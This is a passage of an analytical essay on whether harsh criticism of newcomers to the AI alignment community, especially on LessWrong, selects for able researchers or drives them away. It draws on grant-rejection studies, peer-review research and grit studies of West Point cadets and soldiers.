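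Almost all of these people were also established users. Somebody who left after one bad thread would not have had 2,000 karma or a reputation that made either side want to quote them. Arnold wrote that new users, like established ones, often complained about nitpicking comments that seemed to miss the point, but he gave no number.

Davis thinks banning Achmiz from the whole site was unnecessary because authors can already block a commenter from their own posts, as eight users had done with him. But authors need 50 karma to do this on their personal blog posts and 2,000 to do it on front-page posts, so a newcomer publishing a first post can't.

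Falkovich's change of mind suggests another reason why newcomers may suffer more. He had found Achmiz very critical and not very nice, and this affected his opinion of him. After Achmiz explained that he was disagreeable on purpose, Falkovich stopped taking the criticism as a sign of hatred and began to like it, even though Achmiz hadn't softened it. An established user can learn what a critic is like over many threads, but a newcomer has to guess from one comment.

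### People who exclude themselves

Many more people read a harsh exchange than take part in it, and someone who watches a stranger go through Habryka's seven steps may decide never to post. People can also exclude themselves when they hear that only researchers above a certain level should stay in the field.

In *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022), a student who was leaving Stanford University to work on alignment objected to an idea they took from an earlier post about who should do technical research and who should instead try to delay dangerous AI. The idea was that people are "X% researchers" who should stay only if X is high enough. The student's main objection was that people improve, so nobody can be very confident about a person's potential after a single year. The student also guessed that constant hints that people aren't good enough contribute to burnout. One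 commenter replied that the earlier post had never told weaker researchers in general to stop.

In 2015, at a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches techniques for clearer thinking, a senior person told another commenter outright that they were probably not smart enough for alignment. The reasons given were that the commenter had avoided mathematics in high school and never entered a contest. By then the commenter had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for nearly seven months. They stayed because other senior people encouraged them, and in 2017 the person who had said this took it back. The commenter added that they had not yet done much impressive alignment research, so the original judgement may not have been as wrong as the retraction implies.

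A third person in the discussion drew the opposite lesson, that too much encouragement had harmed them. They had tried alignment research, concluded they weren't good enough, and wished they had given up sooner. They wanted career guides to tell people like them plainly not to try, although they weren't sure they would have believed it. They now had a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning.

Several commenters defended filtering. One compared alignment with medicine, where students who fail organic chemistry or do badly on the entrance test can't become doctors, and argued that bad alignment work can do real damage. Another replied that other fields rarely tell people so openly that they may not be smart enough, and that too many people react by ruling themselves out. Aspiring doctors also get their organic chemistry grade after a course, while the judgement in 2015 came at a first workshop.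 One participant had heard from researchers that less than six months of research is hard to evaluate, and that one or two years is more realistic.

The most interesting defence came from a commenter who argued that filtering makes sense when a few people produce most of the value and nobody knows how to train more of them. In the commenter's example, an army should search for exceptional generals if each is worth a thousand good ones, but the search matters much less if each is worth only three.

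The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also implies that mistakes do more harm. Suppose that ten of a thousand newcomers would do exceptional work, each worth a thousand times as much as the work of any of the other 990. The field then loses more by driving away one of the ten than by losing all 990. If exceptional work is worth only three times as much, driving away one of the ten is equivalent to losing three ordinary newcomers. So the more unequal the contributions, the more important it is that early judgements don't discourage an exceptional person, and in the previous section's model a harsh filter easily loses such a person if they have thin skin. Unequal contributions are a good reason to reserve scarce mentoring for the most promising people, but a poor reason to tell the others to leave, unless the others take up attention that the promising ones need.

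People already in the field also doubt their own ability. In early 2023, a visitor to Berkeley, California, interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually with around 30, and wrote short anonymous portraits based on some of their accounts. Most were involved in alignment. One young AI safety researcher avoided asking any question that might sound stupid, because he had come to find mentors and feared they would dismiss him. Another kept half-formed ideas private until they would be hard to dismiss at once. A third developed ideas by free association, then rewrote them heavily for LessWrong to hide this.

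The visitor chose some of these stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, so they aren't evidence of how common such fears are. The first researcher had partly changed his mind by the time the portraits appeared, and one new arrival felt he had finally come home, among people who took the end of the world seriously. All of them were still in Berkeley when they spoke. Their caution is a treatment effect, because it had changed what they were willing to say but hadn't removed them from the field.

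Fear of criticism can keep someone from posting at all. One LessWrong user described starting a draft, thinking of so many possible objections within an hour that they lost all motivation, and never opening it again. *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, a June 2022 thread for basic questions, promised a safe place to ask and requested that readers assume good faith even when a question looked like trolling. Its organizers evidently thought such fears were common enough to need a remedy. Only a survey of people who read the forums but never post could show how many of them have something to contribute and keep quiet out of fear.

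People with good positions elsewhere can also withdraw. In a comment thread about alignment research, Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, wrote that critical rhetoric would not drive him away, but that he worried about its effect on other OpenAI employees. He also worried about a further breakdown of communication with the AI companies that may have to use alignment methods. He did not report that anyone had left. An employee who stops reading the forums because of their tone still has a job and colleagues, and may well be highly able.

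### Downvotes and silence

Newcomers who describe a bad start on LessWrong often complain less about cruel replies than about getting no reply. *Why am I getting downvoted on Lesswrong* is by a user who had been posting for about four months, had read the recommended beginners' guides, and had collected so many downvotes that they could no longer take part. Nobody had explained what was wrong. In *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025), another user described spending hours on a post and getting nothing but a couple of downvotes. This user added that the site then shows such a post to fewer people, so even two early votes can greatly reduce the chance of a useful comment.

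A silent downvote signals disapproval but has no tone, so it isn't harsh criticism in the sense used here. Continuing to post after one still takes some thick skin, and the downvote gives the author almost no information. In the model, it gives thick skin some weight without making the judgement of ability more accurate. A blunt sentence that named the flaw might serve the author better.

One newcomer's farewell post shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes. The newcomer had argued that competition makes alignment impossible, not merely difficult, and said they were leaving because nobody would engage with the argument. Some commenters attributed the poor reception to the essays repeating well-known points, others to their length, visible reliance on AI or political appearance. One commenter linked to earlier discussions, and the newcomer called this the best reply they had received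 so far. Another, who admitted to not having read the essays, thought the downvotes were unjustified and hoped the newcomer would reconsider, but the newcomer still intended to leave.

A better first response might have kept this person involved, and an early list of links would have taken a reader only a few minutes to write. But several of the objections were about the quality of the work, and a polite critic could have raised them too. The author also dismissed most replies as evasion, including some that engaged with the argument. The exchange doesn't show whether alignment research lost a capable contributor.

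Moderators have disputed that newcomers get many downvotes. One reported that this rarely happened, after the team had built a tool that showed them every poorly received new comment. According to the same moderator, the most frequent complaint was about overly critical comments, most of which came from users with low or middling karma. If that is still true, much of the harshness newcomers meet comes from people with little standing in the field. Newcomers can't easily tell these people from senior researchers, so they may take a hobbyist's harsh comment as the field's opinion.

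### Rejection of first posts

Since 2023, LessWrong moderators have rejected many weak first posts before other users could vote on them. The team announced a public log of these rejections in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, where it advised newcomers to start with something short and admitted that its judgement is fallible and its members often disagree. Authors can appeal by writing to the moderators or posting in the site's monthly open thread.

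For a sensitive newcomer, a single refusal is probably easier to bear than downvotes from many users, even though anyone can read it in the log, but it can still be confusing. One author recalled that moderators first called a rejected post too simple and then, after the author added detail, too complex. Finally, a moderator said they would not read it closely enough to decide. The author tried the open thread instead and was eventually banned. This is only the aggrieved author's side of the story, but an author who gets such answers learns little about how to improve.

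AI-written submissions have since changed what a refusal means, because a post can now be rejected for seeming AI-generated. LessWrong's *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from including any AI-generated text but lets established users use AI as an assistant. One moderator reported seeing about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and spending five to fifteen minutes a day skimming, which is little more than a minute per post at best. In 2026, the team announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that software would automatically reject established users' posts if they scored too high on a test for AI-generated text, as it already did for new users.

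In *A letter to the editor* (2026), a new member describes reading the public log of refusals to learn what the site disallows, and being surprised at how many involved suspected AI use. A rise in rejected first posts would therefore be poor evidence that the forum has become harsher. Many of the people who submitted them may have contributed little more than a prompt. Others may have had an idea of their own and asked a model to improve their English. The site's software would reject them for their prose before any critic had judged the idea.

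## Who leaves science after a setback, and how those who stay perform

Forum records rarely show what happened to people who stopped posting. Grant records are more useful because they cover both rejected and funded applicants and include the reviewers' scores. Researchers can therefore compare rejected applicants with funded ones whose proposals scored almost the same.

### A narrow miss at the National Institutes of Health

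Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang made this comparison in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, using applications for the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 averaged $1.3 million over five years. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, and the NIH multiplied their average by 100. The researchers studied applications from 1990 to 2005 that scored within five points of the funding line and came from scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. Five points is half the smallest step in a single reviewer's score.

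This left 561 near winners and 623 near misses. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten characteristics, including sex, experience, and earlier publications and citations.

The method is called a regression discontinuity design. The quality of applications changes gradually with the score, so people just above and just below the line should be nearly alike, but the chance of getting money jumps at the line. If later careers also jump there, the funding decision is the likely cause. The line did not settle every case, because the NIH funded a few applications that fell beyond it. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which has two steps:

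1. Estimate how much landing on the right side of the line raised an applicant's chance of funding, given the applicant's earlier record, institution and year.
2. Use that predicted chance, instead of the actual decision, to estimate the effect of funding on the applicant's later career.

If officials approved a favoured applicant who scored below the line, the exception would not distort the estimate, because the prediction does not take it into account. The design would fail if applicants could move their own scores across the line, but outside reviewers set the scores, and the researchers found no suspicious bunching on either side.

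Narrowly missing a grant led some scientists to leave. One year later, the near-miss group had 11.2% fewer active scientists than the near-win group, and the gap was still 11.8% in year seven, after the winners' first grants would normally have ended. The regression estimate is that a near miss led to "a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently" from the NIH system over ten years. Since the method compares the two groups, this means the near-miss group's rate of leaving was 12.6 percentage points higher than the near-win group's, or nearly 80 additional people in a group of 623.

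The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the near winners, but more of their papers were hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the near winners'. A similar gap persisted in years six to ten. In the regression, the estimated effect of a near miss was 6.1 percentage points over ten years, but with a p-value of 0.041, this estimate is much less secure than the finding that people left.

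### Did rejection drive out the weaker applicants?

The survivors may have done better because rejection removed the weaker scientists (a selection effect) or because it made people work harder or better (a treatment effect). Comparing applicants on either side of the funding line cannot by itself distinguish these explanations. The two groups were alike on the day of the decision, but the hit rates cover only the people who stayed, and later departures could have made the groups different.

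Wang and colleagues first looked at what people had published before they applied. Among both near misses and near winners, those who left had weaker records than those who stayed, so some screening on past performance happened in either case. If a near miss had mainly pushed out weaker scientists, the near misses who stayed should have had better earlier records than the near winners who stayed, but the two groups' records were similar. The additional departures after a near miss therefore did not visibly add to the screening. This resembles fear of posting in the earlier model, which removes people regardless of ability.

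This check is not very sensitive. For a rough calculation, suppose that almost all near winners stayed and that rejection removed an eighth of the near misses. The people it removed would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations below the average applicant before the difference between the remaining groups became statistically significant. The evidence therefore does not show that the additional leavers were weaker, but it does not rule out that they were moderately weaker.

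In a second, tougher check, the researchers deleted near winners until the same share of each group remained, removing those who later published many papers but few hits. This artificially improved the funded group's results, yet the near misses still had a higher hit rate and more citations per paper. The researchers concluded that screening might explain part of the gap but not all of it.

They also checked whether the near misses had done anything differently. Near misses were no more likely than near winners to publish unusually novel papers, change their research direction or find more eminent collaborators. They changed institutions about as often, 40% against 42%. They were slightly more likely to work on fashionable topics, but this did not account for the gap. The remaining possible explanation was effort or determination, which the grant records do not measure.

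If these results are right, both sides of the argument about harsh criticism can cite them, because rejection drove out people who were not clearly weaker and improved the work of those who stayed. The two effects may roughly cancel out. Wang and colleagues estimate that near misses who stayed wrote about 19% more hit papers per person, though this figure was not statistically significant. If 80% of near winners stayed, and therefore about 67% of near misses, and those who left wrote no hit papers, the two groups would have written almost the same number in total.

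### Doubts about the improvement

A larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, has since cast doubt on the idea that rejection improves the researchers who stay. It repeats the analysis with other funders and covers more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in four countries, according to the Research on Research Institute's announcement, *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*.

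The replication showed the original pattern among people close to the funding line who later applied again. Between their two applications, the unfunded scientists published papers cited 6.35 times as often as the average in their field, compared with 3.90 times for the funded ones. But the difference disappeared when the researchers included people who never applied again.

They suggest that collider bias produced the pattern. Rejected scientists may apply again only if their recent papers are doing well, while funded scientists apply again regardless. Among those who reapplied, the rejected group would then look stronger even if rejection had improved nobody's work.

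Deleting weak performers does not necessarily solve this problem. Imagine two equally good groups of 100 scientists, one funded and one unfunded. Twenty funded scientists, chosen at random, apply again, but only the ten most cited unfunded scientists do. Deleting the ten least cited of the funded applicants leaves the top ten of a random twenty, who will usually be less cited than the top ten of a hundred. The deletion test works if everyone who persisted after rejection would also have persisted after success, but it can fail if rejection changes which people persist as well as how many.

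In the original study, Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with anyone who published at least one paper counted as active, whether or not that person returned to the NIH. The near misses still did better. The replication, which used different funders, found an advantage over five years but not over the ten years used in the original study. One of its reviewers noted that the five-year result seemed to be due to a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

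British evidence does not show an improvement either. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 finalists for a first grant from the Medical Research Council. They weighted the applicants so that winners and losers matched on age, institution, earlier publications and other characteristics. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in output or citations. Among women, winners were cited more than losers, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but there was no significant difference among men. The analysis left out 45 losers who won an early-career award elsewhere, which probably made the losers look somewhat worse than they were.

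The evidence that rejection discourages people from trying again is stronger. In the replication's model, 29% of average-quality applicants who had lost applied again to the same funder within five years, compared with 36% of those who had won. A Dutch study found the same tendency. According to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, applicants just below the funding line won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it. Some of this gap arose because they were less likely to apply for other grants, rather than from later reviewers' decisions.

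### How a lost grant differs from a harsh reply

None of these studies measured the tone of the reviews. Near winners and near misses had almost identical scores, and there is no reason to think that reviewers were ruder to the near misses. The groups differed in the decision they received and the money that came with it. A scientist who loses $1.3 million may have to close a laboratory, which could end a career however kindly the panel phrased its comments. A harsh comment on a forum doesn't directly take away funding, so the 12.6 points could overstate the effect of harshness alone.

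They could also understate it. R01 applicants had already spent years in training and built publication records, so they had survived many earlier rejections and had a profession to lose. Somebody posting a first alignment proposal can walk away and lose almost nothing. A near miss is also a fairly encouraging failure. The panel never discussed or scored about half of all R01 applications, so every near miss had beaten those. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell how far their findings extend beyond near misses, or which people are most vulnerable.

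The lack of any personality measure is an even bigger problem for the claim about thick skin, because the NIH data show that people left but not whether they took rejection harder than those who stayed. The leavers may have had better job offers, less supportive departments or families to feed. The data also do not follow people into other work, so a scientist who went on to do excellent research at a company counts as gone if they neither applied for nor held another NIH grant. That scientist may still contribute to medicine, just as an alignment newcomer who leaves LessWrong may still do alignment research elsewhere.

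### When other scientists attack a published paper

Published attacks on a paper come closer to criticism without an attached penalty. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 critical letters, which are short articles that journals publish to dispute an earlier paper, from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and the *Physical Review* journals. Some were very direct, including one in *PNAS* that opened by saying that "all of the numerical results cited in this article are wrong".

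The researchers paired first and last authors whose papers had drawn a critical letter with similar authors who had received none. Each pair had published in the same journal at about the same time and in the same position on the author list. They also shared a field, were of similar career age, and had output and citation rates within 10% of each other over the previous five years. The researchers then compared how each person's output and citations changed from the five years before the letter to the five years after.

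There was no significant difference in either measure, for first or last authors. The criticised papers also continued to be cited at about the same rate as similar papers, except for a slight increase in the more specialised physics journals. So formal public criticism did not noticeably slow these scientists down or spur them on.

This is weak evidence that newcomers can shrug off harsh replies. The strict matching left far fewer authors than papers to compare, so the study could have missed a modest effect. All the authors had just published in a prominent journal, and the letters tended to be about the most cited papers, so receiving one was partly a sign of success. Editors had also screened the letters, and the authors could often publish a reply.

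Few readers seem to have noticed the letters. In the first years after a letter appeared, only about 10% of the papers that cited the criticized article also cited the letter when the article was in a general journal, and about 15% when it was in a physics journal. On a forum, a harsh comment sits below the post, where nearly everyone who finishes reading will see it. If a scientist's embarrassment depends on the size of the audience, the letters were a mild test of how scientists respond to public criticism.

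### Whether rejected first-time authors come back

The closest parallel to a newcomer's first alignment post may be a first submission to a machine-learning conference. Many alignment researchers work in machine learning, and reviewers for its conferences reject thousands of papers a year. But nobody appears to have published data on how often first-time authors submit again after a rejection, compared with similar authors whose papers were accepted.

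Measuring how many people leave after rejection requires a comparison group, because most people do not come back even after success. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026) finds that 1,440 of the 2,033 published authors at a conference on the use of data in education, or 70.8%, had appeared only once. Some were recent newcomers who may yet return, and others were probably students or collaborators from other fields who never intended to. If 75% of rejected first-time authors at such a conference never returned, rejection might account for very few of those departures.

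Small surveys of authors have a different problem, which is that they can miss people who left. *How Visualization PhD Students Cope with Paper Rejections* (Agarwal, Latif and Beck, 2020) analysed answers from 24 doctoral students in data visualisation, only one of whom had left their programme. Nine said that reading the reviews was painful at first, and one recalled "many tears" over a paper rejected more than once. Nobody reported abandoning a paper after repeated rejections, but 11 of the 24 had never had a paper repeatedly rejected or did not answer the question.

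Agarwal and colleagues thought the nine painful experiences might reflect harsh wording and suggested that reviewers be more polite. But the verdict itself may have upset the students, especially if it delayed their degrees. Nineteen of them had discussed their reviews with colleagues or supervisors, who could help them plan revisions in response to a painful review. A newcomer working alone on an alignment proposal may have nobody to help with this.

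*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey in which 28.4% of machine-learning authors said they sometimes avoided submitting to conferences that publish rejected papers and their reviews. A common reason was that negative comments stay public even if they are untrue or the author has since fixed the paper. Some also feared that later reviewers would hold an old rejection against them. LessWrong's public log of refused posts could deter newcomers in the same way. However, the researchers surveyed could submit their papers to other conferences, so avoiding these ones did not mean leaving the field. Their answers also suggest that openness discourages weaker papers, which conference organisers may see as an advantage.

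The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, publishes all its submissions with their scores, reviews and decisions, and these records could fill the gap. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) draws on 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, of which 10,416 were borderline, with 4,922 accepted and 5,494 rejected. The study is about papers, but a researcher could use the same records to follow first-time authors on both sides of the line, as Wang and colleagues did with grant applicants. The borderline range is wider than in the grant study, with the chance of acceptance rising from about 12% at the lowest scores to 86% at the highest, so the comparison would have to adjust for score.

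ICLR also publishes the text of the reviews, so the same researcher could then compare rejected first-time authors who had similar scores but reviews in different tones. If those with harsher reviews returned less often, the decision could not explain the difference, and the quality of their papers could explain only part of it.

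## Whether thick skin and confidence go with research ability

Harsh criticism can improve selection only if thick-skinned people also tend to be more able. In the model's worked example, where the two traits matter equally in determining who stays, the correlation between them has to exceed about 0.37. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who propose alignment ideas. The closest large body of research is on grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues define as perseverance and passion for long-term goals.

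Grit partly overlaps with thick skin. The usual questionnaire has people rate themselves on eight statements. Some, such as "Setbacks don't discourage me", nearly describe thick skin. But half are about whether a person's interests stay constant, and someone can work on one problem for ten years and still be miserable after every hostile review.

### The first summer at West Point

New cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, start with a summer of training known as Beast Barracks. *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success* (Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues, 2019) used ten years of records on 11,258 cadets. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of academic and military grades, but grit and physical ability predicted who would finish Beast Barracks better than cognitive ability did. Before training began, cadets with higher cognitive ability tended to have less grit.

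*New Evidence for the Power of Grit* (Pinker, 2019) quotes Duckworth as saying that grittier people "are not necessarily more able", and reports that completion fell among cadets at the top of the ability range. This looks like a small version of the complaint about alignment, in which a harsh start keeps the gritty people, who are if anything slightly less clever.

Wetzler, Farina and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,140 cadets from a single class who had filled in the grit questionnaire on their second or third day in 2015. The correlation between grit and entrance exam scores was −0.09, far too small to notice in everyday life. With fitness and grit held equal, a cadet who scored one standard deviation higher on the exam earned first-semester grades 0.63 standard deviations higher. A difference of one standard deviation in grit, with fitness and exam scores held equal, went with grades only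 0.11 standard deviations higher.

Beast Barracks is also a weak filter, since only about 3% of cadets leave during it, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Even if those who left were always the least gritty in the class, their departure would raise the average grit of the rest by just 0.07 standard deviations.

A 2009 paper by Duckworth and Patrick Quinn made the effect sound much larger by reporting that cadets one standard deviation above average in grit were 99% more likely to complete the summer. The psychologist Marcus Credé pointed out that 95% of all cadets completed it, compared with 98% of the grittiest (KPBS, 2016). The well-known 99% figure was an increase in the odds, and Duckworth agreed with the correction (APR, 2016). Odds of 19 to 1 mean a 95% chance of finishing, and doubling them to 38 to 1 raises the chance to about 97%. That nearly halves a cadet's risk of leaving but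 hardly changes the composition of the class.

### How admission could produce the negative correlation

Cadets have already passed a much stricter filter than Beast Barracks. *United States Service Academy Admissions* (Hanser and Oguz, 2015) covers applicants for the classes of 1992 to 2001, about 13% of whom received an offer. West Point scored each applicant on academic results (60%), leadership (30%) and physical fitness (10%). The score wasn't the only consideration, but it let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is how collider bias arises.

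Hanser and Oguz's correlation tables show the bias. The correlation between entrance test scores and fitness was −0.06 among 33,463 applicants with complete records and −0.20 among 11,286 admitted cadets. It was more negative among cadets because West Point had turned away most of the applicants who were weak in both, not because being clever had made people less fit.

The admissions score contains no grit questionnaire, but it does include an appraisal by a high school teacher, who rates, among other things, whether the applicant stays composed under pressure and copes with a demanding schedule. The correlation between this appraisal and test scores was 0.17 among applicants and 0.08 among the admitted. If admission lowered the correlation between grit and test scores by the same 0.09, the correlation of −0.09 in Wetzler and colleagues' class would correspond to about zero among applicants.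 If admission lowered it by 0.14, as it did for fitness, the correlation among applicants would be slightly positive.

These adjustments are rough because the two sets of cadets were about twenty years apart, but their direction is probably right. In simulations by Huber and colleagues, rejecting even 5% of applicants in this compensating way created a misleading negative correlation. The West Point data therefore don't show that gritty people are less able, but they do make a strong positive correlation between grit and test scores unlikely. If the correlation were 0.37 among applicants, it should still have been clearly positive among cadets after shifts of this size.

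### A course that many candidates quit

Selection for the US Army's special operations forces removes far more people. In a 24-day course, candidates navigate across country with heavy loads, under time limits and without help. About half usually choose to withdraw. In *The grit effect*, Eskreis-Winkler, Shulman and colleagues (2014) measured 677 candidates at the start of the course, of whom 58% finished. These figures exclude candidates who left for medical reasons.

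| One standard deviation more of | Odds of finishing multiplied by | Odds multiplied by, with the other traits, age and schooling held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Grit | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Intelligence | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| Physical fitness | 1.79 | 1.72 |

For a candidate with a 58% chance of finishing, one standard deviation more of grit would raise the chance to about 64%, while the same increase in intelligence would raise it to about 69%. These odds imply that the finishers were about 0.2 standard deviations more intelligent and 0.1 standard deviations grittier than the average candidate. So this notoriously punishing course selected for both traits, but more for intelligence. At least for soldiers, this supports the claim that harsh filters select for toughness, but counts against the claim that they select for it instead of ability.

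The correlation between grit and intelligence among the candidates was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. These candidates had also been selected, since all of them had already completed a 30-day preparation course.

*The keys to success* (da Silva, Mair and colleagues, 2026), a German study of special forces selection, reports much larger effects, with correlations of over 0.7 between final ranking and both conscientiousness and cognitive performance. But some of the correlation is built in, because the ranking takes psychologists' assessments into account. The analysis also covers only candidates who finished. The number of candidates is secret and could be small, since a correlation of 0.7 can be statistically significant with about ten people.

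Physical ordeals are a loose analogy for harsh criticism. A researcher who drops a proposal because of a correct objection has done the right thing, whereas a soldier who gives up on a march has failed the task, and the army may need the endurance that the march tests. Criticism carries information about the work, so a person can respond to it wisely or foolishly, which isn't true of a heavy rucksack. Candidates on an army course also know that it is meant to be hard on everyone, but a newcomer whose post attracts one contemptuous reply may reasonably take it personally. Finishing a course measures persistence and is only weak evidence of how good a soldier the person will become.

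Selling is a closer parallel than a march because it involves being turned down by strangers. Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues also surveyed 442 sales representatives at a timeshare company. Six months later, only 45% were still making sales. Representatives who scored one standard deviation higher in grit had 1.38 times the odds of staying.

The sales study also measured neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotion easily. Its opposite, emotional stability, is the nearest standard measure of thick skin. It made almost no difference to who stayed: one standard deviation more multiplied the odds of staying by 1.03, with a plausible range from 0.86 to 1.24. This one result isn't conclusive, because earlier studies had found that emotionally stable people do stay longer in sales jobs. The representatives also averaged 12 years of sales experience, and the people most upset by refusals may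 have left the trade long before. Still, the result suggests that grit shouldn't be treated as a substitute for thick skin, since only grit predicted who stayed, even though it correlated with emotional stability at 0.48 among these representatives.

### The link between grit and achievement

An intelligence test measures only part of what good alignment research requires. Achievement over months or years is a closer measure in some respects, because it also reflects diligence, judgement and the willingness to finish things. *Grit* (2007), the original grit study, found that grit explained an average of 4% of the variation in outcomes such as grades and educational attainment.

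*Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) is a meta-analysis of 88 samples with 66,807 people in total. It found a correlation of about 0.18 between grit and performance, which means that grit explains roughly 3% of the variation in performance. The correlation between grit and cognitive ability was just 0.05, according to a summary of the meta-analysis in *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* (Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt, 2019). That paper also studied a representative sample of German workers and found that grit was associated with higher income and more prestigious jobs, but only about a third as strongly as cognitive ability was.

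Some of the findings suggest that 0.18 is too low an estimate for thick skin. Perseverance is the half of grit that most resembles thick skin, and it accounts for most of grit's link to performance. When Credé and colleagues adjusted for conscientiousness, perseverance still predicted academic performance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25, while constancy of interest, the other half, did not. Iowa State University (2016), where Credé worked, also reported that perseverance alone predicted high school grades better than the overall grit score.

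Persistence also matters more when people care about the goal. In *Putting the Goal Back into Grit*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2020) followed 549 Finnish pupils and found that the roughly 17% who were both persistent and strongly committed to an academic goal got the best grades. People who write alignment proposals in their spare time presumably care more about alignment than many schoolchildren care about their marks, so persistence might matter more among them.

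Other findings lower the estimate. Grit is hard to distinguish from conscientiousness, and as Nautilus points out, many of the studies that made grit famous never compared the two. Some of the 0.18 correlation therefore probably reflects being organised and hard-working, which doesn't help anybody endure contempt. The correlation may also depend on what people believe about talent. In Wetzler and colleagues' class, grittier cadets earned better grades if they believed talent is fixed, but there was no clear link among cadets who believed it can grow.

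To put these figures into the model, I take them at face value and again assume that ability and luck count equally and 20% of newcomers stay. If the correlation between thick skin and ability is 0.18, harsh criticism selects abler people than the gentle filter does only if thick skin counts less than about 0.38 times as much as ability. That limit rises to about 0.57 if the correlation is 0.25 and falls to 0.10 if it is 0.05.

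| Correlation between thick skin and ability | Mean ability, gentle filter | Mean ability, thick skin weighted equally | Mean ability, thick skin weighted as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The last column shows that, at a correlation of 0.18, even the ideal amount of selection for thick skin raises the mean ability of those who stay by less than 0.01 standard deviations, and too much lowers it by about 0.09. Nobody controls how harsh a comment thread becomes, so a field that relies on harshness to improve its selection risks a moderate loss for a tiny gain.

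This assumes that thick skin correlates with the ability to do conceptual alignment research about as strongly as grit correlates with school grades and wages. That is a large assumption, because students get grades every few months and diligent ones know roughly what the examiner wants, while a conceptual researcher may work for years without finding out whether an idea was right.

### Confidence

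Research on scientists is more directly relevant, and at first sight it suggests that confidence goes with research ability. In *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, Gregory Feist (1998) pooled studies that compared more creative scientists with less creative ones. The more creative scientists tended to be more self-confident, dominant, ambitious and open to new experience.

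This would raise the estimate of the correlation if confidence had helped make these scientists creative. But success also makes people confident, and a scientist who has had several good ideas has good reason to trust the next one. Such comparisons also include only people who became scientists, so they leave out those who gave up early, the group that matters most here. A newcomer's confidence before any success may be a much poorer guide to ability than an established researcher's.

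Confidence can also influence how people judge others. In *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012), Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion and colleagues tested whether people who overrate themselves gain standing in groups. In one of their studies, 242 business students marked the items they recognised on a list of historical names, events and literary works, some of which were invented. Students who claimed to recognise more of the invented items had gained higher status in their project groups by the end of the term.

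Claiming to recognise a historical figure who never existed doesn't help with a business project, so in this case the groups were rewarding something other than competence. Overconfidence means believing you are better than you are, so it can't be a sign of ability. A harsh reply is less likely to drive away a confident newcomer, and if alignment researchers respond to overconfidence as the students did, they are also more likely to take that newcomer's next proposal seriously.

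A gentler tone would not remove the second advantage, because polite critics may be just as impressed by an assured manner. They might even be more easily impressed, if politeness stops them from asking a confident speaker the question that would expose a bluff. That is a fair reason to question speakers bluntly, though it doesn't justify contempt.

### Disagreeableness and original ideas

Contrarians hold unpopular views and don't mind stating them. The closest standard personality trait is disagreeableness, a tendency to be argumentative, critical and unconcerned about pleasing others. Many people believe that disagreeable people are more original, and originality is an important part of ability in a field without an accepted solution.

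In *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, Samuel Hunter and Lily Cushenbery (2015) studied having original ideas separately from getting others to adopt them. They asked 201 students to plan a marketing campaign, first alone and then in groups of three. Disagreeable students were no more original when they worked alone, but they were better at getting their original ideas into the group's final plan. A second experiment, in which people exchanged ideas in an online chat, suggested that being disagreeable helps little, and can even hurt, when the others support original thinking.

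Writing a marketing plan in an afternoon, as the students did, is very different from working on alignment theory. But the distinction matters because it suggests how people in a harsh field could mislead themselves. If agreeable and disagreeable newcomers have equally good ideas, but only the disagreeable ones keep pressing theirs after a contemptuous reply, then most of the original ideas the field remembers will come from disagreeable people. Its members could easily conclude that disagreeableness produces originality, when only disagreeable people were heard because of the members' own harshness.

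### The argument that thick skin is part of ability

Defenders of harsh criticism have a better argument than any of these correlations, and it is specific to alignment. It has three steps:

1. Conceptual alignment research lacks quick experiments that could vindicate a correct idea, so a researcher with a correct but unpopular view may face years of disapproval.
2. A researcher who minds disapproval will tend to drop the view, soften it or move to a more popular topic.
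3. The ability to produce correct research in this field therefore includes the ability to disregard what other people feel about it.

If this is right, school grades and sales figures are poor guides to alignment research, because success in school or sales seldom requires disagreeing with colleagues for years. The correlation in alignment could then be well above 0.18.

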